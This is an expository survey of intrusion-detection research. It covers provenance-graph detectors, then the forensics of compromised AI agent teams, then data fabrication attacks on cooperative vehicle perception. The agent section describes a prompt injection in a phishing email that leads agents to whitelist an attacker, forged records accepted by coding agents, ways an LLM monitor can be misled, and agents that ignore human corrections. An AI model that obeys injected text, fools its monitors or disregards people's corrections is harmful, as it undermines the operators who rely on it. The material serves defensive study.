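A detector that flagged all 162,724 nodes within two steps of the E5-THEIA attack would have no false alarms and no misses under the neighbourhood method. But only 69 of those nodes, or about one in 2,400, belong to the attack. At a minute per node, an analyst would need about 2,700 hours to read them all.

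The neighbourhood grows fast in the parcel company's graph because the loader, which is one step from the shell, read 50,000 files. Those files are all two steps from the shell, so they count as hostile. A detector could flag a thousand of these harmless files, miss the shell and still score well.

Jiang and colleagues' labels are much better for measuring an analyst's workload, but *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) found that they omit several attacks described in DARPA's own reports, including a phishing email with a malicious attachment. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) showed that changing the labels can change a detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, even if its alerts stay the same.

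### Simpler detectors catch up

Jiang and colleagues also built a detector, Orthrus, that identifies individual nodes. Like Kairos, it predicts relations between nodes. It takes the nodes that were more surprising than anything in a harmless validation period, divides them into two groups and reports only the more abnormal group. Bilot and Pasquier (2025) report in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* that, in tests on six datasets, Orthrus found at least one node from every attack and raised fewer false alarms than the earlier detectors.

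In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading detectors in one framework and concluded that they were not ready for practical use. They identified nine shortcomings. For example, researchers had tuned their own detectors but not the ones used for comparison, and some had used test data to train part of a detector. Results also varied widely between identical runs. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) describes the current version of the framework, which includes ThreaTrace, NodLink, Magic, Kairos, Flash, R-CAID, Orthrus and a new detector called Velox.

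Velox uses a small neural network to predict the relation between the two nodes in an event from their names, such as a file path and a command. It ignores most of the graph, including the nodes' histories and neighbours. Yet it matched or beat the best detectors on five of seven DARPA datasets, while running faster and using less memory.

That comparison used attack detection precision, which is close to 1 if a detector can find at least one node from every attack with few false alarms. It suits a team that needs one good alert to start an investigation, but it doesn't measure how much of the attack the detector recovers.

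In August 2026, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested an even simpler rule. Their allowlist flags any process whose program name or path did not appear during training. They compared it with learned detectors, including their own, Theseus, on four datasets from the third exercise. All the learned detectors had to set their thresholds without seeing the test data. The table gives results for two of the datasets. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high:

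F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Detector | Cadets precision | Cadets F1 | Theia precision | Theia F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 0.429 | 0.021 | 0.177 | 0.273 |
| Velox | 0.883 | 0.007 | 0.141 | 0.097 |
| Orthrus | 0.600 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Magic | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Theseus | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.605 | 0.251 |

The allowlist had the best F1 on all four datasets. On Theia it found about 60% of the attack processes, although more than four in five of its alerts were false. On Cadets, 88% of Velox's alerts were correct, but it found fewer than 1% of the attack processes. Velox could warn a team about the attack but would do little to help them reconstruct it.

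The graph may still be useful despite these scores. Theseus uses it, and with a lower threshold its F1 on Theia rose to 0.623, well above the allowlist's. Guerra and colleagues found that threshold by trying several on the test data, so a defender could not have known to choose it. Theia has the most complete records of the four datasets, with a command line for nearly every process, compared with 3.1% of processes in FiveDirections. More complete records may allow a more complex detector to do better, but four datasets are too few to be sure.

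An allowlist of known program names would probably have missed the LiteLLM malware, because the malware ran inside Python, which every AI developer's machine already uses.

Simple rules may have succeeded because DARPA's attackers used conspicuous names on computers with repetitive routines. Bilot and Pasquier raise this possibility and cite earlier criticism of the scripted background activity. *GRASP* (2026) disagrees that repetition is a weakness, because central servers and industrial systems do repeat the same work. That is reasonable for those machines, but it doesn't apply to a laptop or a server that runs new code every day.

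### Tests at real companies

In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services, which cover about 5,000 Windows computers and 10,000 Linux cloud servers. They measured performance mostly by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random hostile node above a random harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

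One test used a real attack that had taken over more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. Four of the five detectors had AUCs below 65%. The fifth, NodLink, had an AUC of 92% and found 86% of the hostile nodes, because the attackers' encoded commands looked unusual. It also flagged almost 40,000 harmless nodes.

That number overstates the work, because one program can produce hundreds of nodes if it runs repeatedly. Xiao and colleagues grouped NodLink's alerts by the underlying program or file, which reduced about 67,000 nodes to 433 items, of which 112 were hostile. A team could check all 433 in a few days.

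Orthrus made the opposite trade-off. Over ten runs, it flagged an average of nine of the more than 31,000 hostile nodes, along with nine harmless ones. A defender could easily review eighteen alerts, and the nine real ones would be enough to expose the attack. But in the results the team grouped by program, Orthrus flagged six harmless nodes and no hostile ones, so a defender could not rely on it.

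Real computers also changed much more than DARPA's. In the third exercise, over 96% of processes had less than 20% unfamiliar activity. On the real computer used for comparison, only about 65% did, and about a fifth had only unfamiliar activity. On a Windows computer that changed daily, three detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items during a week without attacks. Grouping similar processes cut NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25% to 10%, which is still far too high when attacks are rare.

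Detectors also did worse on machines they weren't trained on. AUC fell by an average of 27% when the training data came from a different computer, and by 38% when it came from a different operating system. Results on OpTC are more encouraging. Cheng and colleagues trained Kairos on one day of data from six of the dataset's computers and tested it on all the computers in the dataset. *Whetstones* (2026) also reports that a small model trained on 12 OpTC computers worked on others during the same period. This is probably because OpTC's computers ran similar scripts, so six or 12 could represent the rest.

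### What the graph needs

The graph needs complete records, and even DARPA's are incomplete. Guerra and colleagues found that up to 59% of the raw events in a DARPA dataset referred to objects other than processes, files and network connections. The usual graph omits these events, so detectors that use it can't examine them. FiveDirections had gaps of up to 8.5 days, and about 7% of its records were out of order.

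Late records are a problem here too. If the training server's log reached Kairos an hour after the database server's, Kairos would have to either wait for that log before adding the export to the graph, or add the export without its cause and recalculate every later state and score once the log arrived.

Linking activity across machines is harder than the hand-built example suggests. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) notes that each computer inside the OpTC network has several addresses. Of the three detection studies it compared, only one appears to have combined each computer's addresses into one node. A tool that treats each address as a separate machine can lose the intruder's path where one machine connects to another. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that the documented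 attack times in OpTC often differed by seconds from the times in the logs.

Most of the recent retests avoid this difficulty. PIDSMAKER treats OpTC as three separate computers with one attack each, and *Where the Numbers Come From* excludes correlation between machines. The evidence is therefore much stronger for tracing an attack within one computer than across a network.

Storage limits how far back an investigator can trace. Cheng and colleagues put OpTC at a few dozen terabytes. If it were 25 terabytes, each computer would have produced about 5 gigabytes a day, and a company with 1,000 such computers would need about 450 terabytes to keep 90 days of records. Deleting records sooner saves money but can remove evidence of how a slow attack began. Analysis also needs a lot of memory. PIDSMAKER's developers recommend at least 100 gigabytes for the smallest datasets and 500 for the largest.

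Anomaly detectors also need to train on normal activity with no intruder present. Xiao and colleagues studied an information thief who had broken in before anyone installed a detector, so the training data already included the theft. NodLink still detected the theft because the hostile activity was rare, but the other four detectors did at best slightly better than chance. When normal behaviour changes, retraining can remove the resulting false alarms. After one retraining, Kairos stopped raising its two false alarms on a later day of an E5 dataset. But retraining also makes the detector vulnerable to the patient intruder that Axelsson warned about.

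The graph also doesn't cover a supplier's systems. In the Drift case, a perfect graph of a customer's own computers would have contained no trace of the theft, because the thieves copied the data directly from Salesforce. The supplier's logs could provide the missing records if they identified the same requests and sessions, but DARPA's datasets don't test this.

### From office computers to AI platforms

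These datasets record activity on ordinary office computers and servers. They contain no model training, AI agents or clusters of specialised AI chips, so detection and false-alarm rates measured on them can't be applied to an AI platform.

The method should also work on AI platforms, because they too run processes that read files and open connections. The Hugging Face intruders entered through datasets, took credentials and moved to other machines, much like the intruder in the hand-built graph. With complete records, an investigator could probably have traced this path. We don't know whether a detector would have distinguished it from the platform's normal activity.

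How well a detector works probably differs between parts of a platform. A server that only runs a finished model repeats the same few operations, so even an allowlist might work well. A server where agents write and run new scripts for every request would be closer to Xiao and colleagues' ever-changing computer, where false alarms were common. The closest evidence available comes from their cloud servers, but Xiao and colleagues don't report results for AI workloads separately.

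Poisoned training data would be harder still to detect. The training program reads a poisoned file the same way it reads a clean one, so the graph contains the same edge. If investigators learn from another source that the file was poisoned, they can use the graph to trace which models were trained on it. An operating-system graph also records that one agent sent data to another but not the content of the message, so researchers build separate graphs of agents' actions and messages.

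## Finding the compromised agent in a team of AI agents

A compromise can spread from one AI agent to another through the meaning of a message. If an outsider's email convinces the first agent in a team that a dangerous sender is safe, the other agents may act on that conclusion without seeing the email. To find where the compromise began, investigators need to know what the agents told each other and on whose authority each one acted.

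### One phishing email and four agents

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated security team of four agents, which handle triage, threat intelligence, automated response and incident reporting. An attacker sends a phishing email with hidden instructions presented as coming from a "trusted relay". Because of these instructions, the triage agent prompts the others to release the quarantined mail and to add the sender to the allow list, so that the filter lets the sender's mail through. The later agents trust what they receive, and the team releases the phishing mail and reports the campaign as resolved.

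Each agent's own log can look correct. The four logs might read like this:

| Agent | What its log contains | Why it looks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Read a suspicious email; reported that the sender is a trusted relay | Reading suspicious email is its job |
| Threat intelligence | Received the report; added the sender to the allow list | A trusted colleague supplied the report, and this agent may edit the list |
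| Automated response | Found the sender on the allow list; released the mail | Mail from allowed senders should go through |
| Incident reporting | Found nothing in quarantine; reported the campaign as resolved | The quarantine really is empty |

The attacker's text appears only in the triage agent's log, but the first harmful action is in the threat-intelligence agent's log. An investigator who started from the allow-list edit would find an ordinary request from another agent. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question whoever gives them instructions.

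### How readily agents believe each other

Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for the phishing attack, but *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that similar attacks, carried in messages between agents, succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent test system. Attacks meant to turn one compromised agent into a failure of the whole system succeeded 28% of the time and did the most damage per success.

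Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They planted forged records among genuine files about fictional events and asked the agents questions with two possible answers. Each forgery had two visible flaws. It was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

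In one test, Claude Code's main agent read the files itself and accepted the forged answer to only 1 of 180 questions. When it had to delegate the reading to a cheaper model, it accepted 75 forged answers. When it delegated to a model as strong as itself, it accepted none. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from having a weaker model read the files, rather than from delegation itself.

This may happen because the cheaper model often left the forgery's flaw, a missing reference line, out of the summaries it sent back. The main agent noticed the missing line every time it read the files itself, but only 96 of the 180 summaries mentioned it. The main agent accepted the forgery after 22% of the summaries that mentioned the flaw and 64% of those that didn't. These omissions may not be the whole explanation, because another type of forgery showed no link between omission and acceptance.

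Both products resisted forgeries that contained an explicit command. This casts some doubt on the phishing example, although a false claim that a sender is trustworthy is more like a forged record than a command. A strong main agent isn't always safe either, since Codex accepted one type of forgery for 172 of 180 questions without delegating anything. The attack failed in a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with a single search, so making the original easy to check may help.

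### A cheap gate and an expensive inspector

A language model can inspect every action an agent takes, but each inspection uses compute. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a gate, a set of rules that takes little compute to run, to choose which actions the model inspects.

The agents send records to an isolated log that they can't read or edit. The records cover their operations, their written reasoning, and the data they exchange with the outside world. Before an agent acts, the gate checks the action against its rules. A rule can cover a single action, such as a certain type of shell command, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead.

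If a rule applies, the system holds the action while the inspecting model reads the agent's task, its recent records and a description of the rule. The model then rates the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious rating or three suspicious ones, the system flags the agent, blocks the action, shuts the agent down and saves the model's explanation for investigators.

In the phishing example, the gate selects the allow-list edit, and the inspector traces it to the injected instructions. The system blocks the edit and isolates the threat-intelligence agent before any mail gets out. But the compromise began with the triage agent, which the email misled. If that agent keeps running, it could pass on another false claim.

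Zhang and colleagues did not write the final rules by hand. They started with one broad rule and had a language model, the same one that served as the inspector, revise the rules and the inspector's instructions over five rounds, using runs with known outcomes. The system kept a revision only if it raised this score:

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (cost ÷ starting cost)

Halving the starting cost is therefore worth as much as detecting another 5% of harmful runs.

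### Results on recorded runs

The main test used OpenAgentSafety, a public collection of recorded runs in which agents did office tasks with tools such as a browser and a chat program. The test set had 81 harmful runs and 68 safe ones, all from tasks not used for tuning. Usage is measured in tokens (word fragments).

| Method | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Inspections per run | Tokens per run |
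|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than full inspection and halved the false-alarm rate, but it missed more harmful runs. Full inspection caught ten runs that the gated system missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the revealing action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the log recorded by number without the button's text, so the gate could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the model inspected the relevant actions but rated them too mildly.

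The detection rate also depends on whether refusals count as alarms. The inspecting model's provider sometimes refused to process records with harmful content, much as hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm, which was reasonable because 14 of the 15 runs with refusals were harmful. But those 14 runs made up almost a quarter of the gated system's 59 detections, and without them its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

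The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. It was 5.9% in the main test but 24.2% on another set of runs that the researchers had held back to check the tuning. Even 5.9% would be high in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1.2% of the gated system's alarms would be real, compared with about 0.7% for full inspection.

OpenAgentSafety mostly tests whether an agent obeys a harmful request or makes a careless mistake, so it can't measure how well the method detects a compromise that spreads between agents. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues built two small teams of agents. In one, an outside attacker sent messages to get a secret key. In the other, an already compromised agent tried to get another agent to destroy a data store by describing the task as routine maintenance. With or without the gate, the inspector caught all ten attacks on each team and flagged none of the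 ten harmless runs. The gate cut token use by 82% for one team and 86% for the other.

These results are promising, but the harmless runs were an easy test because the gate had almost nothing to select. With no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The tests also used recorded runs, so they don't show how well the monitor would block actions in a live system.

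### Checking the evidence against rules

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a system that compares the recorded evidence with written rules about which agents may contact each other, who may use which tools, which actions need approval and in what order the steps must happen. For example, a policy could require a policy check, a risk assessment and a person's approval before any privileged action based on outside content. The allow-list edit would then need an approval on record, however convincing the triage agent's message was.

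The system gives each expected event one of four states.

| State | Meaning for the required approval |
|---|---|
| Observed | A valid approval record exists |
| Unobserved | No record exists, although the logs that should hold it were working |
| Violated | The records establish a breach of the rule, such as an edit made before the approval |
| Unknown | A log was down, or the records conflict |

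The system separates "unobserved" from "unknown" because a missing record means little if the log was down. A late record can change the state. For example, if an approval record arrives 45 minutes late, the system changes "unobserved" to "observed" but keeps the earlier finding in its history.

Brömme warns that a deviation from the rules is not proof of an attack. A manager may have approved an edit by phone, or the policy may be out of date. Even if an agent breaks a rule right after reading a malicious document, the document may not be the cause. Before suggesting a link, the system needs an identifiable untrusted source, evidence that its content reached the agent, and a sequence of events consistent with that link. This caution is sensible, but a defender may have to block a dangerous action before anyone can establish its cause.

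A system like this can't detect harm that the rules allow, but Zhang and colleagues' inspector might. The two could work together, since Brömme's design accepts other detectors' findings as evidence. Only Zhang and colleagues have test results, because Brömme has not tested the design.

### Who delegated what to whom

To trace a compromise, an investigator also needs to know which request each action served. Suppose the parcel company's order agent works on two requests at once: an honest customer's refund and an export that began with hidden instructions in an email. Its log contains six actions. If each request led to at least one of them, the log is consistent with 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways of dividing the actions between the requests.

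*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that no analysis is guaranteed to group actions correctly by request if the logs don't record which request each action served. Standard tracing identifiers are often not enough, because they follow a chain of calls between programs, and an agent that retries a failed step or runs several searches in parallel can start new chains for the same request.

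The proposed solution is a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway labels every action with an identifier for the delegation, meaning the authority that a person or service gave the agent for a task. If the agent passes part of the task to another agent, the gateway links the new delegation to the original. An investigator can then list every action that followed from one request, whichever agent took it.

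Mishra and Sharad tested the gateway on simulated data with 100,000 agents and on a small working system that produced about 70,000 events. In simulated tasks with parallel steps, standard tracing identifiers typically recovered only 6% of the actions that belonged to a delegation. The gateway recovered all of them, but this was guaranteed because the correct answers came from its own records. The test shows how badly the alternatives can do, but it doesn't measure how accurately the gateway would label actions in a real company.

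The gateway also can't record actions that bypass it. In the simulation, 80% of tool calls went through it. If each step of a five-step intrusion independently had an 80% chance of being recorded, the record would be complete only 33% of the time. The gateway doesn't detect malicious instructions either. Its record would show that the export came from the email agent's request, but someone would still have to read the email to find out why the agent made that request.

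### Following text through every handover

Taint tracing marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark to everything the data influences. In ordinary software, a tool can do this by following each copy of a value through memory. Following copies doesn't work well for agents, because an agent that summarises an email may repeat a false claim from it in different words.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that looks for three ways untrusted content can influence an agent: the agent can repeat or rephrase it, let it affect a decision, or store it and use it in a later session. In the phishing example, the triage agent's message repeats the attacker's claim, and the allow-list edit is a decision based on that claim. Brömme describes NeuroTaint as an offline tool, so it suits investigating an attack better than blocking one as it happens.

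Marks also have to persist between sessions. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the mark to each entry in an agent's memory, so a claim from an outside email is still marked when another agent reads it weeks later. The paper also notes that NeuroTaint does not protect its marks cryptographically, so an intruder who could alter them might make an outside claim look like the company's own.

Another approach sends a claim's source and supporting evidence along with the text. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this on chains of five agents. The approach preserved the meaning of claims better than passing on the text alone, and it reduced unsupported additions. It does not check whether a claim is true or stop a false one, but an agent that received the claim "the sender is a trusted relay" with the source "the sender's own email" would have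 good reason to doubt it.

Dependence explosion is a problem here too. If the triage agent has 200 emails in its working text, a strict system would mark everything the agent writes, so the mark would not help find the malicious email. Developers can keep text from each source separate and test which parts affected the result, but that adds work.

### Records a compromised agent can't edit

The usual protection for a log is a hash chain, in which every record includes a hash of the one before, so any later change to a record breaks the chain. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that this adds about 22 microseconds per event, whereas a model call typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

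A hash chain can't show that an agent left something out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a protected log for AI agents, explicitly doesn't aim to guarantee that the log is complete. The log protects only the events that reach the recorder, so a compromised agent that never reports an action would leave an unbroken chain.

Records from other systems can fill gaps in an agent's log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a company whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in a chat window. The mail gateway shows that the email went out, but the authorisation server has no record of an approval. An auditor with only the agent's log might think the company had followed its policy.

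Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, make outside records the basis of a whole design for investigating agents. They object that in most current systems "the record is produced by the suspects". Their recorders sit outside the agents' control at five points:

- calls to a model
- calls to a tool
- messages between agents
- writes to memory
- delegations

Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing number reveals a gap. The recorder also labels the origin of incoming text, and agents can't change the label. Under this design, investigators may describe events from a sealed log, but to claim a cause they must also replay the events without the suspected action. To name the person or organisation responsible, they also need independent records from different organisations.

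HANSARD is a design that Sardianos and colleagues have not built or tested, and they leave open whether a busy system could handle the overhead. It can't record anything an agent does through a channel that has no recorder.

### Shared memory, delay and misled inspectors

Shared memory can hide who changed what. Reid and colleagues describe an accidental case in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and files. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another looked for the list, couldn't find it, and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. An intruder could plant a false belief the same way, and a log of messages would not show the belief passing through a file.

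Reid and colleagues recommend labelling each change to a shared file with its author and evidence. Sardianos and colleagues also propose an alert whenever an agent writes untrusted content to memory without a recorded check. Both ideas are good in principle, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, says that tracing the origin of memories "remains underdeveloped". Labels also can't identify a culprit if the harm came from many small, reasonable changes by different agents.

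Delay is mainly a problem for inspection. Mishra and Sharad's gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls when recording them, but inspection by a language model takes much longer. If each inspection took three seconds, inspecting every action would add about 24 seconds to an average run in Zhang and colleagues' test, and their tuned gate would reduce that to about 7. They offer the gate as a way to limit delay, but they measured tokens rather than time. A short wait is easier to justify for an allow-list edit than for a routine search.

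An attacker's text can also mislead the inspecting model, because the model has to read it to judge it. Protecting the log doesn't help, since an accurate log preserves the misleading text. Brömme proposes isolating the inspecting model, so that it has no power over the rules, credentials or stored evidence, and treating its verdict as one piece of evidence among several. Brömme acknowledges that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues have not tested their inspector against attackers who try to deceive it, and leave this to future work.

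An agent's reasoning can mislead an inspector too. Sardianos and colleagues record the reasoning but don't accept it as evidence of what caused an action, while Zhang and colleagues show it to the inspector. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 supports the more cautious approach, because its monitor flagged far more of the model's actions once the reasoning was removed. But reasoning can also reveal a compromise, so a defender could inspect risky actions with and without it and investigate when the verdicts differ.

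If refusals count as alarms, an outsider could also get an honest agent shut down with text that triggers a refusal. In one case, the provider refused to process a record because the task asked for screenshots "silently", and accepted it once the researchers removed that word.

### Reporting a compromised agent

Other companies can learn from a compromise only if the victim reports enough detail. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to propose what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It would include the following:

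- the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started it
- messages between agents, and everything they read from or wrote to memory
- the origin or version of outside data
- the tools each agent could use, and those it did use
- how much freedom the agent had by design, and how much it exercised

In the phishing example, such a report would connect the allow-list edit to the triage agent's message and the original email. It would also show whether a person could have stopped the edit.

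Current law may not require this report. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, a compromise must cause harm to trigger that duty. If the inspector blocked the allow-list edit in time, the company would probably not have to report the attack, even though other companies could learn from it.

The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic took six to eight months to find its January breach, so a company that kept logs for only six months might have deleted the evidence by then. Detecting an attacker who slowly alters an agent's memory could take even longer.

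Detailed reports can also create risks. The proposed list includes the authentication tokens an agent used. A working token in a report could cause another breach, so a code that identifies the token without granting access would be safer. An attacker might also break into a system to force its owner to reveal confidential information in the report, or alter logs to make the report wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest fixed categories instead of free text for standard reports, and different levels of detail for the public, researchers and courts. They leave open which details should be mandatory and how long before and after an incident a company needs to keep records.

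## Vehicles that share sensor data: telling an attack from a late message

In cooperative perception, nearby vehicles exchange sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects its own sensors can't reach. A receiving vehicle has a fraction of a second to decide whether to use a report, and often can't check it directly. Messages also arrive late, and a late report gives the wrong position for a moving car, just as a forged one would.

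Suppose one of the parcel company's vans is about to turn across oncoming traffic, and a parked lorry blocks its view. A taxi on the other side of the lorry has a clear view. About ten times a second, the taxi scans the road with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and broadcasts the results. Depending on the system, it sends raw lidar points, partly processed features from a neural network, or a list of detected objects. The van combines the taxi's data with its own.

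An intruder who controls the taxi can hide an oncoming car or invent one. Digital signatures don't help, because the taxi has a valid credential and signs the false data itself. The van therefore has to judge the content of the message.

### The difference test

The usual test predicts what a neighbour should report, subtracts what it does report, and raises an alarm if the gap is too large:

difference = |reported position − predicted position|

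alarm if difference > threshold

The prediction can come from the van's own sensors, from where the object was a moment ago, or from other vehicles.

Suppose the oncoming car travels at 30 metres a second. If the taxi's message is 0.1 seconds old when the van uses it, the car has moved 30 × 0.1 = 3 metres since the taxi measured it, so stale data alone causes a 3-metre error. With a 1-metre threshold, the van would raise a false alarm about an honest taxi. A threshold just above 3 metres would prevent this, but a compromised taxi with fresh data could then misreport the car's position by about 3 metres, nearly the width of a lane, without being detected.

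The van can do better by correcting for the message's age:

current position ≈ reported position + speed × age

If it knows the age to within 0.01 seconds, the remaining error is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 metres, and the 1-metre threshold works again. The correction assumes a steady speed, so hard braking at 8 metres per second squared adds 0.04 metres of error if the message is 0.1 seconds old, and 1 metre if it is half a second old. The correction is therefore much less useful for very late messages, such as those on the Army's weak battlefield links.

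Delay also makes moving objects appear behind their true positions along their paths, with faster objects further behind, while parked cars appear in the right place. If the taxi's message places one car a metre to the side and everything else correctly, delay is a poor explanation. The van could use a tighter threshold for sideways differences, although an attacker could respond by shifting the car's reported position only along its path.

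### Why the correction needs honest clocks

The van calculates a message's age from its timestamp, which the sender writes. A compromised taxi can put a current timestamp on data that is 0.1 seconds old, so the van makes no correction and places the car 3 metres too far back. The taxi can also backdate fresh data by 0.1 seconds, which makes the van place the car 3 metres too far forward. In both cases, the taxi measured every position it sent. A faulty clock in the taxi would cause the same errors without an intruder.

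The van can compare a message's timestamp with its time of arrival and reject the message if the timestamp is later. But a message stamped 0.1 seconds before it arrives looks like any other slightly late message.

An intruder who can't alter messages may still be able to delay genuine ones or resend old ones. *SafeCoop* (2025) recommends checking timestamps, tracking sequence numbers and comparing times across vehicles. Sequence numbers would expose a repeated message from an uncompromised taxi, but a compromised taxi can assign any sequence numbers to its own messages.

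*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on the clocks inside a single vehicle. The attacker interferes with their synchronisation, so that data from two sensors appear to match in time when they don't. The attacker could get in through the vehicle's diagnostic port or plant malicious code during manufacturing. If that vehicle also shared its data, it could send wrong times to nearby vehicles without its owner knowing.

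Some researchers treat deliberate lateness as an attack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses a public dataset of vehicle messages in which misbehaviour includes deliberately sending correct data late. A busy radio channel can produce an identical message, and the receiver can't observe the sender's intent. The cause of the delay hardly matters to the van, which shouldn't rely on a stale position anyway. It matters more to a security team deciding whether to investigate the taxi.

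### An early test of attack and defence

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tests both attacks and a defence. The attacker in these tests controls the software and sensors of one participating vehicle, but can't take over the others or break the encryption. The attacker tries to add a nonexistent car to a victim's view or remove a real one.

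The simulated tests covered 300 scenarios for each goal, with three to five connected vehicles and a target within 30 metres of the victim. The attacks succeeded in 86% to 99% of scenarios when the vehicles shared raw lidar points or features. When the vehicles shared finished object lists, adding a ghost worked 98.7% of the time, but removing a car worked only 0.3% of the time, because one honest report was enough to keep the car on the list.

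For the road tests, the team drove three lidar-equipped Lincoln cars at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, then ran the attacks on the recorded data. In one scenario, Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped for a car that didn't exist. In another, it failed to give way to a car the attack had hidden, and reported a collision.

The defence is called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). Each vehicle divides the ground around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and shares this map. The receiver merges the maps and compares them with the objects it has detected. A detected car on ground that another vehicle measured as free may not exist, and an occupied patch with no detected object may contain a hidden car. CAD raises an alarm if the conflicting area exceeds a threshold, so it is a difference test based on area instead of distance. The maps also include each object's motion,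 so the receiver can adjust the objects' positions to match the time of its own latest scan. The whole check takes 92 milliseconds, just within the 100 milliseconds between scans.

Zhang and colleagues report that CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Their detailed results for raw lidar and features are lower, at 81% to 84% of attack scenarios. The figures agree if the 91.5% counts only successful attacks, since dividing detected attacks by successful ones gives 91.6%. False-alarm rates in these tests ranged from 2.0% to 5.6%.

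Even a 3% false alarm rate would give the van about three false alarms a second, if the rate applies to each object and the van tracks ten objects at ten scans a second. More than 80% of CAD's false alarms concerned objects over 60 metres from any honest vehicle, so ignoring distant objects would reduce the false alarms to roughly one every two seconds. The van still couldn't brake for each one. On the road recordings, CAD gave at least 1.5 seconds' warning before a collision or hard braking.

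### What a tenth of a second does to detection

Zhang and colleagues also delayed each lidar scan by 0.1 seconds with a probability of one half. The rates below are lower than the rates for attacks alone because they include ordinary perception mistakes as well as attacks.

| Condition | Ghost objects detected | Missing objects detected |
|---|---|---|
| No added delay | About 80% | About 40% |
| Half of scans late, no correction | 35% | 15% |
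| Half of scans late, with correction | 60% | 40% |

Without the correction, the delay cut detection by more than half. Zhang and colleagues describe the corrected results as close to those for perfectly synchronised data. That is true for missing objects, but detection of ghosts was still about 20 percentage points lower. The comparison is approximate because the alarm thresholds may have differed.

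The same delays had very little effect on the attacks, so an attacker can benefit from a slow network without having to slow it. Because the delays were random and not caused by an attacker, the test doesn't show how CAD would perform against a compromised vehicle that falsified its timestamps.

Few later studies test detection under a measured delay. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) notes that most research on problems such as latency and interrupted communication leaves out malicious participants. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025), for example, tested driving on 32 routes, under conditions that included late messages and position errors. Studies of attackers mostly report their main results on data without added delays. These results can still be compared with the size of the timing error.

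### Shifts about as small as the timing error

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tested an attacker who slightly shifts the reported position of a real car, without adding or removing any objects. In the paper's driving scenarios, the attacker aimed for a position no more than 0.5 metres from the true one. A good correction for the data's age still leaves 0.3 metres of error, so a threshold can barely separate this attack from a late message.

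In this study, CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that allows a shift of 1.5 metres along the road, the distance the car travels in 0.05 seconds at 30 metres a second. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, CAD caught 47% to 73% of shifts between 0.5 and 2 metres in simulation, but only 4.6% of smaller ones. On data from real roads, it caught only 21.5% of shifts between 0.5 and 2 metres, because the vehicles' maps disagreed a good deal even without an attack.

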